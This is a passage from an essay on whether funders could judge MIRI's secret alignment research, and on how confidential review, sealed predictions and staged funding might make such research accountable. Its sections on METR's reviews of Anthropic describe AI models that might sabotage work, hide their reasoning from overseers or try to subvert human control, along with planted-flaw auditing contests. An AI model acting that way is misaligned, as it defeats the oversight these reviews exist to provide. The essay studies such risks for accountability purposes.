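Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, had made its most careful assessment before the policy existed. Most of the technical advisers and outside academics in its 2016 review of MIRI's papers were not impressed. Open Philanthropy summed up the discussion by comparing the work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also doubted that the agent foundations agenda would do much for AI alignment, whatever the quality of the mathematics. A MIRI employee later acknowledged that the write-up was quite critical and not an endorsement, but said that neither side had yet had time to explain its thinking in detail.

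Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. MIRI had drawn attention to the risks of advanced AI before almost anyone else, and Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own judgement of the research. In Goldman's terms, outside experts had disagreed with MIRI about the value of its papers, while its track record of noticing an important problem early counted in its favour. But a group can notice an important problem early and still be bad at solving it.

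The next grant, in 2017, was $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of the logical induction work by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also begun to fund many other AI safety groups, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over theirs. As in the system David describes, an expert told the patron that the work was good, and the patron more than doubled its annual support. But this praise came from a single reader, and the less favourable reviews still stood.

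In 2019, after MIRI had adopted nondisclosure, Open Philanthropy awarded it about $2.65 million over two years, and in April 2020 about $7.7 million over another two years. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, paid part of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy set the size of both grants with the help of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group who knew the effective altruism community well and recommended how to divide money among its organisations. The public explanations were short and described no assessment of the unpublished research.

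Open Philanthropy therefore gave more as outsiders had less evidence they could check. The 2016 grant came with long explanations and critical reviews of named papers, while the 2020 grant was about fifteen times as large and relied mainly on a committee's appraisal. There are innocent reasons for this. By 2020, Open Philanthropy had much more money for AI safety, MIRI had a larger staff to pay, and the committee's members may have learned things in conversation that they could not repeat. A funder can also reasonably back a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. Still, the 2020 grant came only eight months before MIRI scaled back a programme that was using much of its money, and by MIRI's account, progress had already been slower than expected the previous year.

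### Funds that choose on behalf of others

The Long-Term Future Fund pools money from individual donors and lets a small team of managers choose where it goes. The fund gave MIRI $50,000 in 2019 and $100,000 in 2020. In 2020 the fund cited MIRI's track record, the people MIRI had hired, and a paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted.

The paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, defends functional decision theory, and an early version was circulating by 2017. Its acceptance by a leading journal is good evidence, because the referees were philosophers who had read the argument and had no reason to favour MIRI. MIRI also asked Larks to mention the paper in 2019, after he noted academic philosophers' complaint that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the work they were criticising. He had thought the philosophers' objections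 to MIRI's theory were mistaken, but he found this complaint convincing and suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation.

However, the paper was on a subject MIRI was still publishing about. It showed that MIRI could do respectable philosophy, but the unpublished programme needed people who could build software and find a new kind of optimization. Much of MIRI's track record also showed skills other than the ones the programme needed. MIRI came third among organisations doing technical AI safety research in a count of citations for 2016 to 2020, but most of its influential mathematics dated from before the policy.

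Hiring was better evidence about the private work, since new employees got to see it. An engineer who could earn more at a technology company and chose MIRI was risking more than most donors. But recruits had to accept the job before they saw much of the research. Some had also learned about the problem partly from MIRI, which met them at workshops it helped run for computer scientists interested in AI risk. The number of engineers who still believed in the research after a year or two would have been more informative. Most of the engineers left after MIRI's leaders gave up on the main project.

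The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were small for an organisation of MIRI's size. The $100,000 would have covered about five days of its spending in 2020, so the managers' approval may have been worth more to MIRI than the money. Larks thought many donors gave to the fund to support smaller projects they could not reach themselves, and he wrote in 2020 that they would probably have to see its grants to large organisations as a mild "tax". One commenter found this reasonable but would not feel taxed if a meaningful share of the money went to unfamiliar projects. Larks preferred the fund not to support organisations that could raise their own money, because donors could evaluate them directly. MIRI could raise its own money, but donors could not evaluate it.

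MIRI also received support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund asks several recommenders to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation. A computer program uses their answers to calculate how to divide the money, and the recommenders can discuss their differences and revise their figures before the funder decides. This process shows where recommenders disagree, which a single committee vote often does not. In Goldman's terms it is still appraisal, and if none of the recommenders has read the research, combining their estimates does not make up for that.

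### Small donors

In MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser, 251 people gave $589,248, an average of about $2,350 each. A skilled professional who studied MIRI's papers for two weeks before giving that much would have spent time worth more than the gift. It therefore made sense for small donors to rely on someone else's judgment, and they did so even when the research was public.

After the 2016 fundraiser, MIRI referred donors to favourable evaluations by Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, and by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) referred readers who wanted to support AI safety to Larks's verdict. The guide was for people who did not want to think through the choice themselves, although Larks had put his decisions in code so that readers would think first.

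Other small donors trusted MIRI's way of thinking. A commenter on the 2019 review said he still endorsed giving to MIRI, although he did not understand its technical research. He had read much of the philosophy that had led MIRI to identify the problem of AI risk, and thought it was good. This is a fair argument from track record. MIRI had taken the alignment problem seriously when hardly anybody else did, and by 2019 many respected scientists agreed that it was a problem.

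Another donor, who gave $10,000 during one of MIRI's winter fundraisers, said he based his decision on a mixture of public information, private information and his own analysis. He published some of the private information and told readers to give elsewhere if their own information suggested they should. Private information can be better than anything in print, because someone who has worked with a researcher for a year knows things about them that no paper reveals. But other donors cannot check it, and people tend to have it about their friends.

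Some people gave despite their doubts. One donor thought MIRI's researchers lacked the background for research closer to machine learning, and he knew that withholding money might make MIRI reconsider. He preferred to give and tell MIRI his concerns, because he thought withholding was uncooperative and MIRI was already moving in a direction he liked. Giving while raising concerns works if the donor can learn whether the organisation listened, which became harder in 2018.

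Commenters discussed a general rule, based on cases like MIRI's, that funders should support people who seem to want to solve the problem and have shown competence by producing work that funders can evaluate. One objection was that hardly anybody can assess either the technical work or the motives. The other was that researchers would learn to produce whatever impresses donors, even if other work was more important. The second objection supports secrecy, since Soares wanted his staff to stop worrying about audiences. But if funders reward past output, the incentive to impress them is strongest for groups that are not yet established, and an established group can raise money on its reputation for a long time.

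### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

MIRI's largest gifts came soon after its admission of failure. In May 2021 it announced that an anonymous supporter had donated cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million. MIRI could spend $2.5 million in each of the next four years and the remaining $5.6 million, approximately, in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million in that currency. The anonymous donor had already given about $1 million in 2017.

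These gifts don't show that donors thought well of the research, because they could have had other reasons to give. Cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply over the previous year, and people whose assets have multiplied in value often give some away, partly because American tax law favors gifts of appreciated assets. The donors may also have admired MIRI's honesty about the failure, or thought its leaders would find something better to do. MIRI had given its supporters a new reason for confidence too, since an organisation that publicly admits a large mistake is probably honest with its donors about other things.

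The gifts made MIRI less dependent on outside opinion. Its reserves rose to roughly five years of spending, and it did not run a fundraiser that winter, so small donors could now apply almost no pressure by withholding money. Larks had warned for several years that large reserves increase the risk of an organisation "going rogue", because it no longer needs to convince donors that it is useful.

### Whether the network vouched for itself

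Many of the people who appraised MIRI knew each other and posted on the same forums, and several had worked for organisations that funded or advised one another. Ben Hoffman's 2017 essay "Effective altruism is self-recommending" criticised the way trust spread through this community. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had earned its reputation through detailed research on global health charities. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and benefited from that reputation while making grants that were much harder to check. Others then treated the amount of money the community moved as a sign of its success. Hoffman compared this to a confidence scheme, in which people trust an organisation because others have trusted it and nobody looks at what it has achieved. His subject was wider than MIRI, but MIRI's funding after 2018 fits the description well.

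Goldman argues that a second endorsement is worth something only if the second expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Suppose a donor starts with a 30% chance that a research programme is good, and that a competent reviewer endorses 80% of good programmes and 40% of bad ones. An endorsement then doubles the odds, which raises the donor's probability to 46%. If an equally competent second reviewer investigates separately and also approves, it rises to 63%. But if the second reviewer always copies the first, it stays at 46%, however many others also copy. If the second reviewer copies half the time and investigates otherwise, an approval raises it only to about 52%.

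The 46% figure also assumes that the first reviewer has something to investigate. If reviewers are equally likely to endorse good and bad programmes when the work is unpublished, their approval leaves the donor's estimate at 30%.

One reply to Hoffman is that any small field looks like this. Few people in 2019 could have judged research on the foundations of optimization, and most of them would have met somebody from MIRI. Specialists in many branches of mathematics also know each other, and nobody concludes that their theorems are false. But mathematicians keep each other honest by checking each other's proofs, and MIRI's friends could not check its private work.

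A better reply is that the network also criticized MIRI. Open Philanthropy published harsh judgements of MIRI's papers. Larks, a former summer fellow who wrote one of the most widely read reviews, refused for years to donate. Academic philosophers and commenters with no ties to MIRI argued with its staff on the same forums. People who just repeated each other's opinions would not have produced this much criticism.

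I think this answers the charge that everyone in the network was copying, but not the complaint about money. The critical opinions were public and detailed, but MIRI's income still rose because a few large funders disagreed with the critics or had other reasons to give. Small donors who saw the grants might have assumed they followed a careful study of the new research, but the last such study Open Philanthropy had described covered papers from before the policy.

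### Investors in Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Private investors have also paid large sums for AI research they could not read about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. It raised $1 billion within three months, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised about $2 billion more, at a reported valuation of $32 billion, and had released no product or research.

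The investors relied mostly on track record. Sutskever helped write the 2012 paper on image recognition that started the deep learning boom, and he led research at OpenAI while it developed its GPT language models. His record was stronger than MIRI's in one respect, because he had built working systems that anyone could try. It was also closer to the work he was now proposing, although nobody had a track record in making a superintelligence safe.

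Investors are better protected than donors. They own part of the company and may be able to sell their shares if someone else still believes in it. They can negotiate for information before they invest, and a startup may show them some of the work it hides from the public. They also usually spread their money over many companies, expecting most to fail and a few to make up the losses, so an investor who puts 1% of a fund into a secretive laboratory can be badly wrong about it without much harm.

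But a company's valuation can rise without progress on alignment. The price that the 2025 investors paid depended on what they thought the company might become, and partly on what they thought later investors would pay. Hoffman's worry applies here too, since one famous investor's decision can persuade the next. Shareholders also care about what the company will be worth, which is only part of what MIRI's donors wanted to know. A laboratory could become very valuable by making its AI systems more capable, even if it had learned little about keeping them safe.

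## Ways to check research that cannot be published

Donors to secret research could ask for something in place of the results, such as a report from someone who has read the work, or a promise to publish it by a certain date. These checks would have to catch idleness, fraud and self-deception. Self-deception is the hardest to catch, because the researchers believe what they are telling donors.

### Rival reviewers in the weapons laboratories

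The American nuclear weapons laboratories use a version of confidential review. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of each warhead, and Sandia works on the other components. The laboratories could test a design by exploding it until the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992. After that, they had to rely much more on experts checking each other's work.

In *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies committee examined how well the laboratories review classified nuclear weapons designs. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore show each other their calculations and the results of small experiments. The reviewers have the necessary clearance and expertise, and as competitors they have a reason to look for mistakes. They can also compare the calculations with records of past nuclear tests. The committee found the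 process generally healthy and urged the two laboratories to keep separate design teams that use different methods.

The committee also found that, outside the major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when work needed a review, who should take part, or what to do about the findings. Sandia had good guidance but could have used more outside experts. In a design study for a replacement warhead, the competing teams had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before presenting final designs to officials. The committee thought this reduced the value of the study, which also left deep resentment at the laboratories.

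Rivals who check each other's calculations would probably notice idleness or invented results. They also protect well against self-deception, since a flaw in one laboratory's method may not appear in the other's. However, both laboratories learned from the same tests and depend on the same weapons programme, so they may share some mistaken assumptions. The committee told the public that the reviews were sound, but the public could not use the report to judge a particular warhead.

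No rival laboratory could read MIRI's notes, and there were no records of past superintelligent systems to compare its ideas with. So a reviewer would have had to judge its deconfusion research almost entirely by argument.

### METR's review of an unpublished report

A closer precedent comes from the AI industry. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the risk was very low.

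METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked a report that Anthropic did not plan to publish in full. In August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report and the version it planned to publish. METR sent back a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and requested more evidence on five points. It wrote a public verdict, which Anthropic checked for confidential information before publication.

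The most useful request was about the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. If developers penalise a model for what it writes there, it may learn to hide its reasons. Anthropic first answered, in good faith, that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR, an outside group, asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

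METR could tell the public that it agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and where it disagreed with the argument. For example, it thought Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. METR had also compared the two versions of the report, so it could describe the redactions without revealing them. It said they were small and clearly marked, and that the only redacted details that mattered to its verdict concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between the two models. Readers therefore knew which details they had to trust METR about.

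METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list or say which assumptions the company had confirmed. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished, and Anthropic had found candidates by asking for volunteers. METR also had to assume good faith on many points, so its procedure was better at finding honest errors than fraud, and a company that set out to deceive it might have succeeded.

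Anthropic's claims were about finished AI models, which METR had tested itself. A reviewer of MIRI would have lacked this advantage, because nobody can test a half-formed idea about optimization by running it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for his company. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives reasons similar to MIRI's. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of what it knows could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators read the evidence and report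 their conclusions.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's access had started. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

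Redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs to check the verdict. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

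Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap". MIRI had the same worry about capabilities, but it is more convincing here because Anthropic's methods were already producing more capable models. McCandlish added that the assessment had begun earlier and was separate from the promise to embed evaluators.

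On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement makes METR's agreement on other points more credible, because the public would learn nothing from a reviewer who could only approve.

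OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI with limited access, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

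The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. He quotes a condition that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which he thinks looks a lot like contract work.

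An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, such a dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking.

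Another difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they should see or report.

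By late November 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements for more limited pilots. The two METR reports came from the older arrangement. These evaluators were studying risks from AI models, and none of them was assigned to judge whether a secret line of alignment research was making progress.

### Sealed predictions

MIRI stopped publishing forecasts after 2018 because it could not predict what it would disclose. A team can avoid this problem by sealing its forecasts, which shows later that it wrote them on time without showing anyone what they were. It works as follows:

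1. The team writes a statement such as "By June 2028 we will have proved that method A fails for agents of type B."
2. It adds a long random string of characters to the end.
3. It runs the whole text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, gives 64 characters.
4. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere it cannot later alter the date.
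5. On the opening date it reveals the statement and the random string, and anyone can run the same function to see whether the fingerprint matches.

Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so the team can't swap in another statement afterwards. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the statement. Without it, if the statement were "Our progress score will be 3", a reader could compute the fingerprints for all five possible scores and see which one matched.

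Scientists once did something similar with anagrams. In 1610 Galileo sent out a jumble of letters that concealed his observation that Saturn seemed to have a companion on each side. Kepler rearranged the letters into a sentence about two moons of Mars. The writer of a long anagram could later choose a convenient solution from the many possible ones, whereas a modern fingerprint in practice fits only one text.

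Opening a sealed prediction shows that the team had written it by the published date, but not that the prediction was hard or that the team did any research to arrive at it. Sealing also makes it easy to cheat by hiding failures. A team could seal ten unrelated predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true, and open only those that turn out right. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so the team has about a 97% chance of at least one apparent success.

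The team should fix the number of predictions and their opening dates in advance, and any prediction left unopened should count as wrong. The team should also seal a probability with each prediction. If it seals ten predictions at 30% each, a reader should expect about three to be right. Six correct would be impressive, because a team whose 30% estimates were accurate would get six or more right only about 5% of the time.

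With these rules, sealed predictions are a good test of self-deception, because researchers must compare what happened with what they wrote instead of relying on memory. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly to reveal surprises. But a team doing no research can seal predictions in an afternoon, and a dishonest team can claim that a secret result matched its prediction. If the result has to stay secret after the opening date, someone outside the team must still read it to check the prediction.

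### The contest between Fior and Tartaglia

A group can sometimes prove that it has a method by solving problems other people set. In the early sixteenth century Scipione del Ferro, a professor in Bologna, found a way to solve equations in which the cube of an unknown plus a multiple of it equals a number, such as x³ + 6x = 20. He kept the method secret because scholars could win money and positions by beating rivals in public contests, but he told his student Antonio Maria Fior.

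In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice. Each set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's required solving del Ferro's type of equation. For example, one was to find a number that makes six when added to its cube root (the answer is about 4.37). Tartaglia had learned that Fior had a method from a great master, and worked hard to find one himself. By his own account, he succeeded days before the deadline and solved all thirty problems in under two hours. Fior solved few of Tartaglia's, which covered a wider range of mathematics.

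The contest worked because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20, since 8 + 12 is 20, without knowing how to solve such equations. The judges could see that Tartaglia had a method without learning how it worked. Someone who had done no work, or who wrongly believed he had a method, would have failed, and a fraud would have needed the answers in advance.

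But the contest also revealed that a method existed. Tartaglia had looked for one partly because he believed that somebody else had found it, and naming a milestone in hazardous research can likewise prompt others to pursue it. Confidential readers can also disclose what they are told. In 1539 Tartaglia told his method to the physician and mathematician Gerolamo Cardano, who promised not to publish it. Cardano later learned that del Ferro had found it first, considered himself free of the promise, and printed the solution in 1545.

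A zero-knowledge proof can in principle do better than a contest when a theorem is public and a team has a complete formal proof of it, because it can convince others that the team's proof is valid without revealing any of the steps. MIRI could perhaps have used this for a result on tiling agents, since the problem was already public. The theorem still has to be stated precisely enough for a computer to check the proof, and outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the theorem matters.

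Alignment research can also have contests, in which one group deliberately trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Anthropic cited trials of this kind in its sabotage report. METR thought they gave little evidence about subtler problems, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. As with Fior's thirty equations, success shows only that the solver can handle the kind of problem someone chose to set.

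Deconfusion research offers few problems suited to a contest because it begins with questions that nobody can state precisely. A contest needs a problem that both sides understand and an answer that a judge can recognise. By the time researchers can state a question in that form, they have done much of the work that Soares calls deconfusion. MIRI could have demonstrated a finished alternative to gradient descent by letting outsiders use a system trained with it. But Soares did not expect such systems soon, and a successful demonstration would have interested the developers he worried about.

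### Disclosure after a fixed delay

MIRI expected to release some results eventually but set no date. A fixed delay would make publication the default, with the team publishing each result after, say, three years unless it could give a specific reason not to. The American government automatically declassifies records of historical value after 25 years unless an agency justifies an exemption.

A research project's delayed release should include its working notes as well as its successes. At the end of each month, the team could give a copy of the notes to an outside custodian, such as a law firm, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. The fingerprint would reveal any later changes to the notes, and the custodian's copy would keep them from being lost. The team could withhold a result it still thought dangerous on the release date only if a confidential reviewer agreed. It would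 then publish the number of results it was withholding and when it would next reconsider them.

Full release of the research notes lets other specialists look for every kind of failure, including self-deception that reviewers with similar views might have missed. However, it comes too late to help a funder decide whether to renew a two-year grant. The prospect of release may deter idle and dishonest researchers, but not self-deceived ones, because they expect to be proved right.

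A team that only wants to think without an audience needs to delay publication by perhaps a year or two, while one that fears speeding up capabilities may want to wait longer. A three-year delay would have suited MIRI's 2017 directions fairly well. The first notes would have come out in 2020, the year MIRI gave up on the project, and other researchers could have begun to work out which of Soares's three explanations for the failure was right.

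### Funding in stages

Venture capitalists often pay a startup in instalments and hold back the next one until it reaches a goal. A funder of secret research can do the same, as long as both sides agree in advance on what would stop the payments. Paying by date alone doesn't check progress. MIRI's anonymous donor of 2021 limited it to spending a fixed amount of the gift each year, but this was not a test of its research.

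Paying in stages limits what a funder can lose, though it reveals nothing about the work. It also gives the funder a reason to act on bad news from a reviewer. Without conditions agreed in advance, funders tend to extend a disappointing project because they have already spent money on it.

The drawback is that the funder will sometimes stop a good project. Suppose a second year costs $1 million, and there is an even chance that the project has stalled by the end of the first. A reviewer correctly identifies 70% of stalled projects but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If the funder stops every project the reviewer flags, it stops 40% of projects and saves $400,000 on average, with a 5% chance of ending a healthy project. This is worthwhile unless a healthy project's second year is worth more than $8 million.

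Many funders of alignment research would value a healthy project's second year at far more than that. They should use a more lenient rule, such as stopping a project only if two reviewers, judging separately, both recommend it. If the reviewers' errors were independent, this rule would stop 49% of stalled projects and only 1% of healthy ones. It would save the funder $250,000 on average, and would be worthwhile unless a healthy second year were worth more than fifty times its cost.

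Stopping conditions also give researchers a reason to hide failure, since they could lose their jobs by reporting it. The funder can reduce this temptation by setting aside a few months' pay for the staff in case the project ends early, including when the staff recommend ending it. It should also avoid requiring a major result every year, because the team would then choose easier problems.

### A five-person project with a two-year grant

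Suppose five researchers want to spend 2027 and 2028 on alignment ideas that they think could also speed up capabilities. They need $1 million a year, and the funder adds $250,000 to close the project properly, whether it ends early or on time.

| Date | What the team does | What the funder and reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Publishes its general aims and agrees to the terms | The funder chooses two reviewers and publishes their names, their access and the stopping conditions |
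| January 2027 | Seals ten predictions with probabilities, five for each year | The funder pays for the first year |
| End of each month | Gives its notes to a law firm and publishes their fingerprint | |
| November 2027 | Opens the first five predictions to the reviewers | Each reviewer reads the notes for five days and interviews every researcher alone |
| December 2027 | Replies in public if it disagrees | The reviewers publish separate verdicts, and the funder pays for the second year or closes the project |
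| November 2028 | Opens the other five predictions to the reviewers | The reviewers repeat their visits and publish final verdicts |
| March 2029 | Publishes an account of what it tried and why it worked or failed, leaving out hazardous details | |
| January 2032 | Releases its notes and all ten predictions | The reviewers approve any exceptions and publish how many there are |

The funder would choose the reviewers and pay them a fixed fee. The team could reject a candidate who might misuse the work, but could not reject one just for disagreeing with its approach. At least one reviewer should not be a friend or former colleague of anyone on the team. This arrangement is a small version of Larks's proposal that major donors read secret work on behalf of smaller ones.

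Every verdict would state whether all five people did substantial work, how many predictions came true, and whether the team could explain its main idea and the strongest objection to it. It would also state what would persuade the team to give up and what the reviewer asked for but did not see. None of this requires technical details. The funder would close the project if the team refused the agreed access or invented results, or if both reviewers thought a second year was unlikely to yield useful lessons.

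Permanent evaluators would be excessive for a group this small. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI amounts to 24 months of one person's work, which equals a fifth of the work the five researchers will do in two years. Two visits by two reviewers, with a day for writing each time, would take 24 days of reviewers' time. At $1,500 a day, this would cost $36,000, or about 1.6% of the grant.

An idle team would probably fail the first review, because it would have few notes and five people would have to describe work they had not done. The funder would then lose $1.25 million instead of $2.25 million. A dishonest team could not pass by writing a year of notes the week before the visit, because the notes would not match the monthly fingerprints. It could invent results as it went along, but the researchers would have to keep their stories consistent in separate interviews with specialists.

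A team that has deceived itself would have the best chance of passing. Checking its predictions offers some protection. If the team had given each of its first five predictions a 70% chance and only one came true, the reviewers could point out that this would happen about 3% of the time if its estimates were accurate. But the team might predict its own progress correctly, proving one lemma after another on schedule about a method that could never make an advanced AI system safe. The reviewers could say they doubted the method, and the team could reply, as MIRI might have, that outsiders often misunderstand this kind of research. Other specialists could not settle the matter until they read the notes in 2032. A funder who expects advanced AI before then should insist on a shorter delay.

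## Whether MIRI was accountable for its unpublished research

A reviewer's verdict or an opened prediction is of little use if nobody can act on it. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum can be a person, such as a manager, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The law need not require any of this, and bad publicity can count as a consequence.

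Accountability in this sense differs from transparency. A hospital that publishes its death rates is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can ask about the figures and act on the answers. A secretive organisation can also be accountable. Intelligence agencies in several democracies, for example, answer to committees of legislators who hear evidence in private. MIRI could therefore have kept its research secret and still been accountable for it, if some forum had been able to examine the work.

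In her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that openness does not make people trustworthy, since an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead its readers. She thought deception damages trust more than secrecy does. She also objected to the targets and league tables that governments were using to hold professionals to account, because people worked towards whatever the tables measured. She wanted professionals to explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence.

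MIRI does fairly well on honesty, since Soares was open about the policy's drawbacks and later about the main project's failure. But the independent assessors O'Neill calls for would have had to see the research.

### Who could have judged the work between 2018 and 2020

Five groups could have acted as a forum for MIRI. Several entries below are uncertain because MIRI has said little about who inside or close to the organisation saw the research.

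| Forum | Could it see the work? | Could it ask questions? | Could it impose a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Unknown | Yes | Yes, by replacing MIRI's leaders |
| Large funders | Unknown | Yes, but MIRI could decline to answer | Yes, when a grant came up for renewal |
| Research staff | Partly, but how much each person saw is unknown | Yes, within limits that former staff dispute | Mainly by leaving |
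| Other alignment researchers | Very little, unless MIRI chose to share a finding | Yes, in public | A little, through MIRI's reputation |
| Small donors | No | Yes, in public | A little, by giving elsewhere |

The board had the strongest formal powers, since the directors of an American charity are legally responsible for it and can normally replace its executive director. At least one director, Anna Salamon, was close enough to the research for Soares to quote her about it in the 2018 announcement. That would have helped her understand the work but made it harder for her to judge it with detachment. When MIRI explained its change of course in December 2020, it described the views of its research leaders and did not mention the board. The directors may have questioned Soares closely about the research every few months, or left it to the staff.

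The tax authorities and state attorneys general can also hold a charity accountable, but they mostly look at how it handles money, so a charity can satisfy them even if its research makes no progress.

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, could have hurt it most by ending its funding. MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, about two-thirds of the year's support. Open Philanthropy could have asked to see almost anything, but it did not say publicly whether it had asked to see the unpublished research. Its 2020 grant covered two years, so when MIRI admitted failure that December, the next decision on renewal was more than a year away.

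The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also awarded MIRI $563,000, which MIRI announced in the same post that reported the failure. The fund may have known that the main project was in trouble and wanted to pay for whatever came next. If it did not know, its recommenders compared MIRI with other applicants without knowing the most important fact about it.

Alignment researchers elsewhere questioned MIRI on public forums, but they could ask only about the general themes of its research. Their disapproval was a weak sanction because MIRI had already decided it could do without most of their feedback. If MIRI did share findings with selected groups, those groups may have been the best-informed judges outside it, but their names are not public.

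Small donors had even less information to judge by. All contributors other than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $1.1 million in 2020, roughly a sixth of the total, so MIRI could have survived even if they had all stopped giving.

MIRI's staff saw more of the research than anyone except its leaders. They could hold MIRI accountable only if they knew enough about each other's work to judge it and could object without much risk. The two most detailed public accounts by former researchers come from people who worked there just before and just after 2018 to 2020, so they are indirect evidence about that period.

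### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who worked on logical induction as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI.

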